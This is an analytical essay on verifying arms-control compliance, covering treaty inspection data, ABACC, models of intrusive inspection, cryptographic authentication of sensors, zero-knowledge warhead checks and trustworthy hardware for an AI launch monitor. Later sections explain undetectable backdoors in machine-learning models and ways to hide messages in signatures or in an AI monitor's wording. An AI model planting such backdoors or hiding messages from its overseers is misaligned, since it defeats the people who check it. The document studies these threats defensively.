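The figures come from a database of agreements made since 1817, built by researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database. In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students spent two days analysing it. *Who Watches?*, by one team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 31 agreements. A mechanism is a single arrangement for checking compliance,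 such as a right to inspect a missile base, so one treaty can contain many.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes three types of inspector in the data: states that inspect each other ("party-on-party"), bodies created by the treaty, and existing organisations. In agreements between two states, 58 of the 61 mechanisms were party-on-party. In agreements among more states, about 20 of 38 were, and treaty bodies or existing organisations handled the rest.

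Institutions had a bigger role when one state suspected another of cheating. They ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for such "challenge" verification, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are adversarial, which would favour a neutral monitor for de-escalation. But challenge inspections are concentrated in agreements among many states, which use institutions more often anyway. The sample is also small, and the majority would disappear if three of those nine mechanisms had been party-on-party. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that states have tended not to use their right to demand an inspection against a violator that a great power protects.

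The figure of 58 out of 61 shows what pairs of states have usually chosen, but it is weaker evidence of what they could accept. The data cover only signed agreements, so they don't show how often proposals for a shared inspectorate failed. Washington and Moscow, whose treaties probably supply many of the 61 mechanisms, each had their own satellites and trained inspectors and little need for anyone else's. The categories also record who inspects, but not who built the equipment or who sees the results. An instrument designed by both sides and one brought by a single side could both count as party-on-party.

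Rivals have at least accepted very thorough checking. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deep inspectors can go and whether the other side can refuse them. Treaties between Washington and Moscow received the three highest scores, from 54 to 59. Open Skies scored 36, and the convention banning biological weapons scored 19. Wan and colleagues credit "political symmetry" for the high scores, since both sides could demand the same access. But the fourth-highest score went to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was far from symmetrical. The scoring also favours long treaties because it gives heavy weight to the number of mechanisms.

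### One agency for Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are the notable case of two rivals sharing an inspectorate. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to verify that they did. The agency, based in Rio de Janeiro, sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors normally work for their own countries' nuclear institutions, but on a mission they report to the agency. Each government appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission.

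The inspectors compare each site's records of nuclear material with what they count and measure there. Since the two countries signed a further agreement in December 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency has also inspected the sites and drawn its own conclusions. Outsiders therefore do not have to rely on the two neighbours' assurances about each other.

Conditions for a joint inspection agency were unusually good. In 1979 Argentina and Brazil settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river. Civilians replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and from 1987 each president visited the other country's once-secret uranium enrichment plants. Neither country had a nuclear weapon, so the inspectors were not examining forces that either relied on for survival. Both had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory, and a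 joint agency let them reassure the world on terms they had helped to write. They were also founding a common market.

The sequence fits political scientist Jane Vaynman's argument, in a 2026 book, that changes of leadership and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible. Rivals who expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

Few of these conditions hold between the United States and either Russia or China. ABACC's work is also slower than a warning centre's, and neither Brazil nor Argentina has publicly accused the other of diverting material, so the agency has never had to settle such a charge. ABACC's record does show that inspectors from two rival countries can work for one body for more than thirty years. Brazil still limited what inspectors could see. In 2004 it kept the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind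 panels to protect their design, and Brazil and the International Atomic Energy Agency took months to agree on how inspectors could work without a full view of them.

### When reassurance exposes a target

Brazil's panels are a mild case of the problem that Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors who check whether a state is cheating may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare, because a state could always prove its innocence by admitting enough inspectors.

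Their model has two requirements. The first is that monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming. With the discounting of future gains left out, that means:

[λ + d(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest benefit the state can get from the deal for complying, and the state loses it if caught. G is the state's gain from a successful programme, and k is the programme's cost. The model assumes that a finished weapon soon becomes known, so success also ends the deal.

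With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 80 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 7 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9d, so monitors need at least a 67 per cent chance of detecting the programme. A more tempting or faster programme would require better monitoring.

The second requirement limits how much access a deal can allow. If access reveals so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting it than by keeping the deal, the other state will refuse. Suppose that any access giving more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would reveal too much. No deal is then possible, because a deal needs at least a 67 per cent chance, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race. If better-designed inspections raised the limit to 80 per cent, any chance of detection from 67 to 80 per cent would work.

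In negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The eventual treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This technology helped make the treaty possible, but so did Soviet leaders' conclusion that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence.

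Iraq in the 1990s shows the opposite outcome. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, so inspectors who investigated the programmes would also learn about his security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and, according to research that Coe and Vaynman cite, reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Having a United Nations inspectorate did not solve this problem. A neutral monitor could in principle report only whether a state was complying, but Saddam had good reason to think that the inspectorate's information reached Washington. Rivals would have the same worry about a neutral operator of an AI monitor.

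In a shared warning system, the secrets at risk are gaps in coverage and detection limits, which an enemy could use to plan a surprise attack. The model also fits warning less well because its monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false accusations would not change their results much, but that a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state might be punished despite complying. In missile warning, nearly all alarms are false, so a government would have to worry about how its rival might respond to one, as well as about what the system revealed.

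### Distinguishability and integration

The gap between the two requirements depends partly on what the monitors are looking at. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify weapons technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access exposes more secrets when integration is high. The study covers 24 technologies, with some divided into periods to make 29 cases.

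| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970 | Limited or no inspections. 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections sometimes acceptable. 6 cases, including nuclear technology | "Dead zone". 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones |

In the dead zone, where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose other military secrets, states reached only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Nuclear technology poses the same difficulty of telling uses apart, since one plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, but inspecting that plant reveals little about a state's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why Argentina and Brazil could let each other inspect their nuclear facilities.

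The classification cannot separate the effect of technology from the effects of other changes. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the missile agreements of the 1970s partly to Soviet silos that no longer looked like space-launch sites, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened at about the same time, and that cell of the table contains only two cases.

The study excludes technologies that only support weapons, such as warning systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of these technologies would be widely used and have uses that are hard to tell apart, which would be a bad sign for a shared monitor. The history of radar supports the second point. A large radar that warns of missiles can also help guide interceptors, so the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed new warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one deep inside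 Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, and maintained for years that it was for tracking objects in space, before admitting the violation in 1989.

Integration is more a matter of design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear command to the network that links its other forces. An AI model that merged data for that whole network would be about the worst system to open to a rival. A separate system with its own sensors and computers that only detected launches would expose much less. The Americans took a similar precaution in Colorado when they gave the Russians a building away from the real command post.

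Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states cannot verify limits on a technology, they should try to regulate behaviour instead. A launch monitor already fits this approach, because it detects an act and does not need to establish what every missile or computer is for. The drawback they mention, that a state learns of a violation only after it has happened, is severe when the violation is a missile in flight.

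### Three inspections or seven

Even a monitor that met both requirements would leave some uncertainty, and someone would have to decide how much is acceptable. *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher's history of the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton, treats this decision as political. Instruments have measurable limits, but whether verification is "adequate" depends on which risks a government will accept and which coalition at home has to approve them.

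In 1963, Khrushchev and Washington deadlocked over the number of inspections a year, with Khrushchev offering three and Washington asking for seven. Washington had originally wanted to inspect the sites of 10 to 20 suspicious tremors a year, according to Science for Peace (1984). Kennedy and Khrushchev each faced factions at home that opposed concessions. According to a 1973 entry in the Congressional Record, the two sides had also left other questions about the inspections unresolved.

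If seismologists could explain all but ten tremors in a year, and one of the ten was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 30 per cent chance of finding the right site and seven would have a 70 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to four, three inspections would have a 75 per cent chance, so better seismology could have helped more than four extra inspections. But seismologists could not determine whether 75 per cent was enough, because that depended on how much a secret test would be worth and how a cheat would weigh the risk of getting caught.

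Opponents of a treaty can exploit doubts about verification. Daley, drawing on Gallagher's work, recounts that both sides of the test-ban debate made technical claims about a real method of evasion, hiding an explosion in an underground cavity. Opponents assumed the conditions that would make this easiest and treated any remaining chance of success as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be.

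Coe and Vaynman think this overstates the role of domestic politics. In their view, hawks are hard to satisfy only because each side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. Gallagher's account seems to fit the 1963 negotiations better. Although Soviet leaders deeply feared espionage, Khrushchev had by then accepted inspectors in principle, and the two governments were haggling over how many.

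The standard can also change after the bargaining is over. In the 1970s the US government asked for "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, with more emphasis on inspections, and judged that two treaties signed by earlier presidents fell short, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. A common American test is whether monitors would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*. For a warning system, "in time" means within minutes. If an agreement relied on an AI model, opponents could always object that nobody had tested the model in some particular situation.

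### Can a better monitor make agreement harder?

Domestic politics adds a feedback loop to the leakage problem that worries Daley. As state A gets better at analysing the data, state B hands over less of it, and opponents of the deal in state A cite the gaps to demand more access. B then assumes the worst about what A could learn and restricts the data further. Daley is writing about declarations of AI training, but the steps would be much the same for missile warning.

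Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitor should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it handles, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Before the monitor is used, technical experts should test how much it reveals when someone asks it many questions or combines its answers with other information. Daley also wants outsiders to test possible ways of cheating under rules set in advance, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical objection whenever a deal is close. He cites the seismologists' Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent for joint testing, though he thinks two decades would be too long for AI.

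The obvious reply to Daley is that automation can reduce spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) gives the example of a human inspector. The host can control his route, but he can still turn his head and remember what he sees. A fixed camera records only what both sides have agreed to. The missile sensor at the Soviet factory is evidence for this, because it made a deal easier at a site where wider human access had been unacceptable. An AI model could go further and act as an information barrier for detailed images, releasing only "missile" or "no missile".

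Even yes-or-no reports can reveal a monitor's sensitivity if a rival can test it often enough. B could launch rockets of varying brightness and note which ones the shared monitor reported. Seven well-chosen launches could narrow the possible range for the faintest detectable flame to 1/128 of its original size. The operators could limit this by reporting only launches above an agreed brightness, but the monitor would then give no warning of fainter ones.

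Vaynman is pessimistic about AI. She judges monitoring technologies by "demonstrable control", meaning that the host can limit what a monitor collects and confirm that the limit holds. A simple camera does well on this test. She rates AI the worst of the four technologies she considers, partly because states keep their algorithms secret. Showing only a short answer on the screen won't reassure a host who suspects that the computer is storing the whole image.

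Her paper also identifies an effect that counters Daley's loop. When satellites and AI let a state learn more from outside its rival's borders, it needs less access inside them, and some of what inspectors might have seen is no longer secret. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers the amount of access a deal requires, but it may also lower the amount that is safe to give. Suppose state A needs six inspections a year and state B can safely allow five. If AI cuts A's need to four and B's limit stays at five, a deal becomes possible. If B's limit falls to three, the two sides are as far apart as before, and if it falls to two, they are further apart. Daley has shown how a better monitor could make agreement harder, but not that it usually would, because nobody has measured which change is larger.

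Filterability would help mainly by keeping B's limit from falling. Daley concedes that it could not stop A's intelligence agencies from combining the monitor's answers with other information, and that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state. Researchers have so far measured and reduced leakage only in a few narrow tasks. A computer's memory can be erased, which gives it an advantage over the inspector who turns his head, but B would need a way to confirm the erasure and that no copy had left the building.

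## Cryptographic theory: sensors, hardware and models that both sides can check

Cryptographers have worked since the 1970s on how two parties who distrust each other can check the same data and equipment. Their methods are strongest for a sensor's readings and weaker for the computers that process those readings. The methods are weakest for a trained AI model, because a 2022 theorem shows that no practical test can find some kinds of backdoor.

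### Readings that the host can see but not forge

Suppose state A buries a seismometer in state B's territory to check that B is not testing nuclear weapons. B controls the ground and the cable, so A needs readings that B cannot forge. A could encrypt them, but then B could not read what the seismometer was sending out of its territory. Gustavus Simmons, the Sandia mathematician who worked on authenticating seismic readings, wanted B to be able to read everything the seismometer sent.

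*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes how this works. The seismometer adds an agreed ending to each reading and encrypts the two together with a secret key. B gets a different key, which can decrypt messages but not create them, so B can check that each message contains only the expected reading before passing it on. If the ending is 16 binary zeros, a message that B invents has a one in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something with that ending.

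Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* described a version in 1990 that uses digital signatures. A tamper-proof module in the seismometer signs each block of data, which then goes to both governments and perhaps to the United Nations. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods like this for the test-ban network. If the states shared a single secret key instead, any state that could check a reading could also forge one. The network's stations now sign their data, and the centre in Vienna ignores recordings with invalid signatures when it looks for events.

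A host may also want to remove sensitive details before sending the data. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public* (2014) describes a device called the Red Box, then under development, that would let the host review and black out data without making the receiver doubt that the rest is genuine.

The weak point in all these designs is the signing key, which may sit in a box on B's soil for years. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, call such systems brittle because anyone who extracts the key can forge readings that pass every check. They would rather rely on physical features too irregular to copy, or on information that many parties hold openly, since a forger would have to alter most of the copies. Measuring the physical features takes much more data processing than checking a signature.

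### A message hidden in a signature

Simmons also found that the signatures on data could carry hidden messages, through what he called a subliminal channel. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a 1978 American plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan needed messages with signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Ten binary digits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so equipment that could hide ten digits could reveal where a missile was.

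In the simplest case, two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same reading. B decrypts whichever one arrives, finds the reading it expected, and lets the message through. A knows about both versions and treats one as a 0 and the other as a 1.

Many signature schemes leave room for much longer messages, because the signer picks a new random number each time. In a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, the signature on a message *m* is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*, that satisfy:

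m ≡ ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here *u* is the signer's secret key, *p* is a public prime number, and *r* is the random number from which the signer calculates *x*. The equation means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by *p* − 1. A dishonest signer can use a secret message as *r*. A receiver who knows *u* can then solve the equation for *r*, while everyone else sees a valid signature. For example, suppose *p* = 23, *u* = 7, *m* = 13, *x* = 10 and *y* = 3. The hidden message is 3, because 7 × 10 + 3 × 3 = 79, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 22. By 1998, Simmons thought that a real signature could conceal a couple of hundred binary digits.

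Simmons's eventual solution was to share control of the keys. In his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, he linked two or more authentication systems so that each party had to trust only the part it had supplied. Suppose A, B and a neutral state each supply a signing module, and a reading counts only if it has all three signatures. B cannot forge readings that show no explosion, and A cannot invent an explosion and blame B for it, as it could if it held the only key. A forgery would need all three to cooperate, so the signatures can also convince outsiders.

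Sharing control can also close the subliminal channel if it covers the random numbers used in signing. Cryptographers have designed procedures in which the host helps to generate each random number and can check that the signer used it. The parties can also choose a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the signer cannot hide information by choosing among signatures.

A sensor's readings could still contain a hidden message in their last digits, where background vibration makes almost any value plausible. Rounding the readings before signing them would prevent this but make the sensor less sensitive. An AI monitor would offer more places to hide a message. A report of "launch" or "no launch" carries one bit of information, but a 200-word explanation could hide dozens of bits in its choice of synonyms. A host worried about leakage would therefore want short reports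 in a fixed format, although analysts would learn less from them about why the model had raised an alarm.

Simmons wrote in 1988 that a complete technical solution was in hand, but he assumed that deception was possible only by manipulating the data. Signatures cannot show whether B has covered the sensor or whether an AI model has interpreted the sensor's readings correctly.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

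Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers introduced in the 1980s, deal with the harder case where the host cannot let the inspector see the data at all. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) uses an analogy about marbles to explain how to apply the idea to warheads.

Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the counts within each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob cannot work out that number because he does not know how many marbles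 were already in the buckets.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a version in which the warhead's owner preloads the detectors with the complement of the image that a genuine warhead should produce. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, and they have no electronics to tamper with. Suppose a neutron beam with nothing in its path produces 1,200 bubbles in each detector. If a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles at one position, the owner secretly preloads that detector with 500. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,200, give or take about 35 from chance, so the inspector sees a uniform image that reveals nothing about the design. A fake that let through enough neutrons for 800 bubbles at that position would bring the detector to 1,300, which exceeds the expected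 count by almost three times the usual scatter.

The host could cheat by preloading the detectors with the complement of the fake instead. So the inspector also tests a reference warhead, perhaps one from a deployed missile the inspector chooses. The host supplies two preloaded sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on which object. If one set matches the genuine warhead and the other matches the fake, the inspector will mismatch them half the time and expose the fraud. A cheating host's chance of passing ten independent rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

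Real tests sometimes miss a mismatch. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated that a cheat's chance of escaping one round is at most:

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

Here *n* is the number of objects, including the reference, and β is the chance that a mismatch passes the test. With two objects and β = 0.1, a cheating host escapes detection in a single round up to 55 per cent of the time, and in all of ten rounds at most about once in 400. Repetition also makes false accusations more likely. If an honest host fails 1 per cent of rounds by chance, it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten rounds. The two governments would have to agree beforehand how many failures count as cheating.

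Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a cover, using seven bubble detectors. They tried one pattern that matched the reference and four that did not, and repeated each measurement ten times. The method confirmed the matching pattern without revealing its layout, and could tell significantly different patterns apart.

Later researchers tried other kinds of radiation and detectors. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated a system that uses slower neutrons and physically scrambles the information before any detector records it. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tested a method that can distinguish between isotopes, such as the uranium used in weapons and the uranium used in harmless substitutes. Sweany, Marleau and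 colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, built an imager that raises an alarm if the neutron count falls outside agreed limits. They ran twenty laboratory trials and concluded that the alarm rates were high enough to encourage a state to comply.

The host's secrets are safe only if it preloads the detectors correctly. If the preload does not match the object, features of the object show up in the image. This risk should discourage cheating, but an honest mistake could also expose part of a real design.

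These experiments show that two sides can check a sensitive physical fact without trusting a computer. The method is hard to adapt to early warning because it compares an object with a reference under controlled conditions, and nobody can repeatedly test a missile in flight against a reference missile.

### A neural network in place of the reference warhead

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge* (2025) proposes replacing the reference warhead with a neural network. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, object that an inspector cannot be sure the reference is genuine, that it might leak secrets, and that it can confirm only warheads of the same design.

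In the simulation, a neutron source 30 centimetres from the object splits some of the object's uranium-235 atoms. The resulting neutrons pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes. The host has plugged 60 per cent of the holes in a secret pattern, which scatters the neutrons so that the 1,024 bubble detectors behind the wall no longer record the object's shape. The network takes the detectors' counts and returns 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake.

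Lyu and colleagues trained the network on simulated warheads and fakes. One simulated warhead was a published, simplified design containing 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 96.3 per cent. In one fake they cut the enrichment to 49 per cent, and in another they removed 4 kilograms of uranium. They also simulated loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a real warhead, and the network was meant to accept these as real. They take this as evidence that the network ignores the design and so protects it.

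It also means the network checks whether an object contains enough weapons-grade uranium, but cannot confirm that the object is a warhead. A state that had promised to dismantle a weapon could present a box of uranium and keep the weapon. Lyu and colleagues did no physical experiment and give no figure for the network's accuracy.

Under their plan, the two sides would run the simulations and train the network together, then seal the finished program. This would make it harder for either side to tamper with the training. The host would still have a way to cheat, because it knows the network and arranges the wall. The host could try millions of patterns on its own copy of the network until one made a fake look real. Lyu and colleagues report no test of this. A machine could choose the pattern at random and hide it from both sides, but then both would have to trust the machine.

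The scheme also protects secrets less reliably than preloaded detectors do. Preloaded detectors produce a flat image, which reveals nothing however often the inspector repeats the test. With the plastic wall, an inspector might be able to average out the different patterns in counts from many inspections and recover a blurred outline of the object.

### Computers that neither side can fully inspect

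Bubble detectors avoid electronics, but an AI monitor needs processors with millions or billions of transistors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that nobody can feasibly check the whole structure of the most advanced chips once they are made. Methods that might reveal the whole structure would destroy the chip. Engineers have proposed several ways to work around this.

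| Approach | How it limits cheating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | One side picks which copies to use and which to take apart | Taking a chip apart destroys it |
| Joint construction | Each side watches the other design and make the equipment | So far it looks feasible only for older types of chip |
| Mutually verified data centre | Both sides build and guard a site that releases only agreed results | Whoever controls the territory can cut it off |
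| Separately trusted computers | Each side uses its own chips, and both inspect the simple parts between them | A mismatch does not show who caused it |

Random selection works better if the monitor does not depend on any single chip. Suppose B supplies 100 chips, and A randomly picks ten to install and 30 to take apart. Assume that taking a chip apart always reveals whether it is rigged. If one rigged chip is enough to corrupt the monitor, B's best strategy is to rig two, which gives it a 13 per cent chance of getting at least one installed without A finding either. If the ten installed chips each calculate the answer and the majority decides, B needs at least six of them to be rigged. Its chance of achieving this undetected is below one in 50,000. Random selection and majority voting do not help if every chip has the same flaw and A's engineers fail to recognise it.

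Joint construction would start earlier, with both sides observing design and manufacture. Harack and colleagues think this could work in factories that make older types of chip, but they consider joint production of the most advanced chips an unsolved problem. A model that classifies infrared signals may not need the most advanced chips, so this limit probably matters less for missile warning than for monitoring AI data centres.

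For sensitive calculations, Harack and colleagues mainly propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and secure together, with neither able to see the other's data. A state being checked would first hand over cryptographic commitments, short strings that bind it to specific data without revealing them. It would later bring the data into the centre, where a program would confirm that they matched the commitments and run the rival's secret tests on them. Only the agreed results would leave the centre.

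Missile warning could work similarly. A and B would send signed readings to the centre, an approved model would combine them, and both governments would receive the same report. Neither would see the other's raw readings, which would avoid much of the filtering planned for the Moscow centre, which was never built. The data centre's location would be a problem, however. If it were in B, B could cut its power during a crisis, and if it were in a neutral country, both sides would depend on long communication links. Harack and colleagues list location as one of the political choices states would have to make, partly because it affects what happens if a state leaves the agreement.

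They estimate that states could verify compliance with rules for AI data centres within a few years of serious effort. They are less confident about agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies, the category closest to a shared AI monitor. They rate such agreements as unverifiable today and "maybe" verifiable after five years of work. They say more research is still needed, including a roadmap for building the neutral data centre.

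*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes reducing what both sides have to trust even further. It assumes that no state can trust a chip it has not made itself, even after inspecting it. Both sides need to trust only simple analog parts that they can examine, such as those that control which way data can travel. Each side repeats the important calculations on its own chips, and the results are released only in an agreed form. Additional sensors monitor for suspicious radio signals or sounds, and the system erases the computers' memory.

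This design suits an AI monitor better than a secure enclave, because the enclave's manufacturer could be in the rival's country. In a shared warning system, A's computer and B's computer could run the same model on the same signed readings and compare the answers. Engineers would have to make the arithmetic identical on both computers, because different chips can round numbers differently and produce slightly different results.

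A mismatch between the two computers' answers might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one digit in memory, and the overview calls for an agreed procedure to find the cause. There would be no time for that in missile warning. If the system reported nothing until both computers agreed, B could block a warning by making its own computer give a different answer. It would be safer to send both answers to both governments immediately and mark them as disagreeing.

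The overview's method of auditing random samples afterwards has the same limitation. It can deter a state that fears being caught a month later, but not one that is about to launch an attack.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace some of this equipment by proving that a computer ran the approved model correctly. Sun's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* describes the first working system of this kind for language models with about 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, presents proofs that a developer trained a network as claimed, but Sun's systems could do this only for networks with about 10 million parameters, which might be enough for a small launch classifier. The proof would show that the training followed the agreed steps, but not that the training data were genuine.

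### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Trustworthy hardware will run a model with a backdoor just as accurately as one without. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, and three colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. A test is efficient if the computation it needs does not grow explosively as the trainer's secret key gets longer.

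Their most general result applies when the buyer can try the model on any input but cannot look inside it. The trainer starts with a normal classifier and adds a signature check. If small details of an input form a valid signature on the rest of it, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives the classifier's normal answer. Nobody without the secret key can create such an input, so A could test B's model on every recorded launch without triggering the backdoor. The trainer can do this to any classifier, as long as secure digital signatures exist.

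A buyer who could look inside the model would probably notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also proved that a backdoor can be hidden from buyers who have the complete model and its training data, but only for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. An honest trainer draws these numbers from a bell curve. A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks identical unless one knows a secret direction, along which the numbers bunch into thin layers. Shifting an input slightly in that direction reverses the model's answer. In one version, detecting the difference would require solving a lattice cryptography problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve.

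This is why inspecting a model's weights (its learned numbers) is not enough. A and B could each study a full copy for years without finding the backdoor. In the simple networks the theorem covers, the altered weights look just like ordinary random ones.

The theorem does not show that someone could hide a backdoor this well from people who inspect a large network trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends it to models that a developer has deliberately scrambled to protect trade secrets, but this requires a stronger cryptographic assumption. Rivals could avoid this risk by refusing to accept scrambled models.

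A backdoor is also useful only if the attacker can deliver the trigger. Forming a valid signature would require exact control of many digits in an infrared image. An attacker could hardly achieve that by changing a missile's flame, because the atmosphere and the sensor add noise, but a host that could insert data between the sensor and the computer could set the digits directly. Authenticating the sensor therefore makes some backdoors much harder to use, even if nobody can find them. Cruder triggers that survive noise are still a danger, and researchers have planted many in experiments by poisoning training data.

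### Removing a backdoor or preventing one

In some cases it is possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed how in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Suppose the correct answer is a linear function *f*. For any random *r*:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user picks a random *r* and asks the suspect model about *x* + *r* and *r*, instead of about *x*, which might contain a trigger. Each of these inputs looks random on its own, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. The user then subtracts the second answer from the first. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. Repeating this with 25 values of *r* and taking the most common result gives the correct answer almost every time, without the user having to look at the model's weights.

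The method works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that versions of it work for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and for some others with a similarly simple structure. Nobody has shown that the difference between a missile and a burning tanker in an infrared image follows such a pattern. Adding a random image to a picture of a missile mostly produces an image with nothing recognizable in it. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, since the 2022 paper also shows how to build a network that ordinary retraining leaves unchanged.

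Joint training would address the problem earlier, while the model is being made. A and B would agree on the program, the training examples and their order, and record hashes of them all. They would also generate the random numbers together. Each would choose a secret number and give the other a hash of it, and then both would reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither could control the result, because neither could change its number after seeing the other's. This would prevent the attack on simple networks described above, which tampers only with the trainer's random choices.

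The two sides would also save the model's weights at regular intervals, so that either could repeat part of the training and check that it led to the next saved version. If the log has 1,000 stages and B tampered with five, repeating 100 random stages would give about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, and repeating 300 about an 83 per cent chance. If the model is small, each side could repeat the whole training on its own computers and compare the final hashes.

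This would show that the weights came from the agreed data and procedure, but not that the data were accurate. If B supplied recordings in which a disguised missile carried the label "civilian rocket", both sides would train the same mistake into the model. They could reduce this risk by recording who supplied each example and training further models that each leave out one side's data. If the model trained without B's recordings were much more likely to flag one type of rocket, A would know which recordings to question. But A could examine them only if B agreed to share them.

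### Signatures that must last for decades

A treaty may need its cryptographic signatures to stay secure for decades, but mathematicians sometimes break signature schemes much sooner. In 1984 Simmons showed at a conference how to hide messages in two signature schemes, and within a week J. M. Pollard had broken one of the schemes.

Suppose a sensor signs a reading in 2027 and the two governments argue about it in 2045. If someone has broken the signature scheme by then, either government could forge a reading and claim it dated from 2027. Replacing the scheme would protect new readings but not old ones. To protect old readings, the two sides could exchange a hash of the whole archive every day. An archive containing a forged reading would then not match the hash both sides had stored in 2027, provided the hash function was still secure. Secrets are harder to protect, because a rival can store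 encrypted data today and read it once it can break the encryption.

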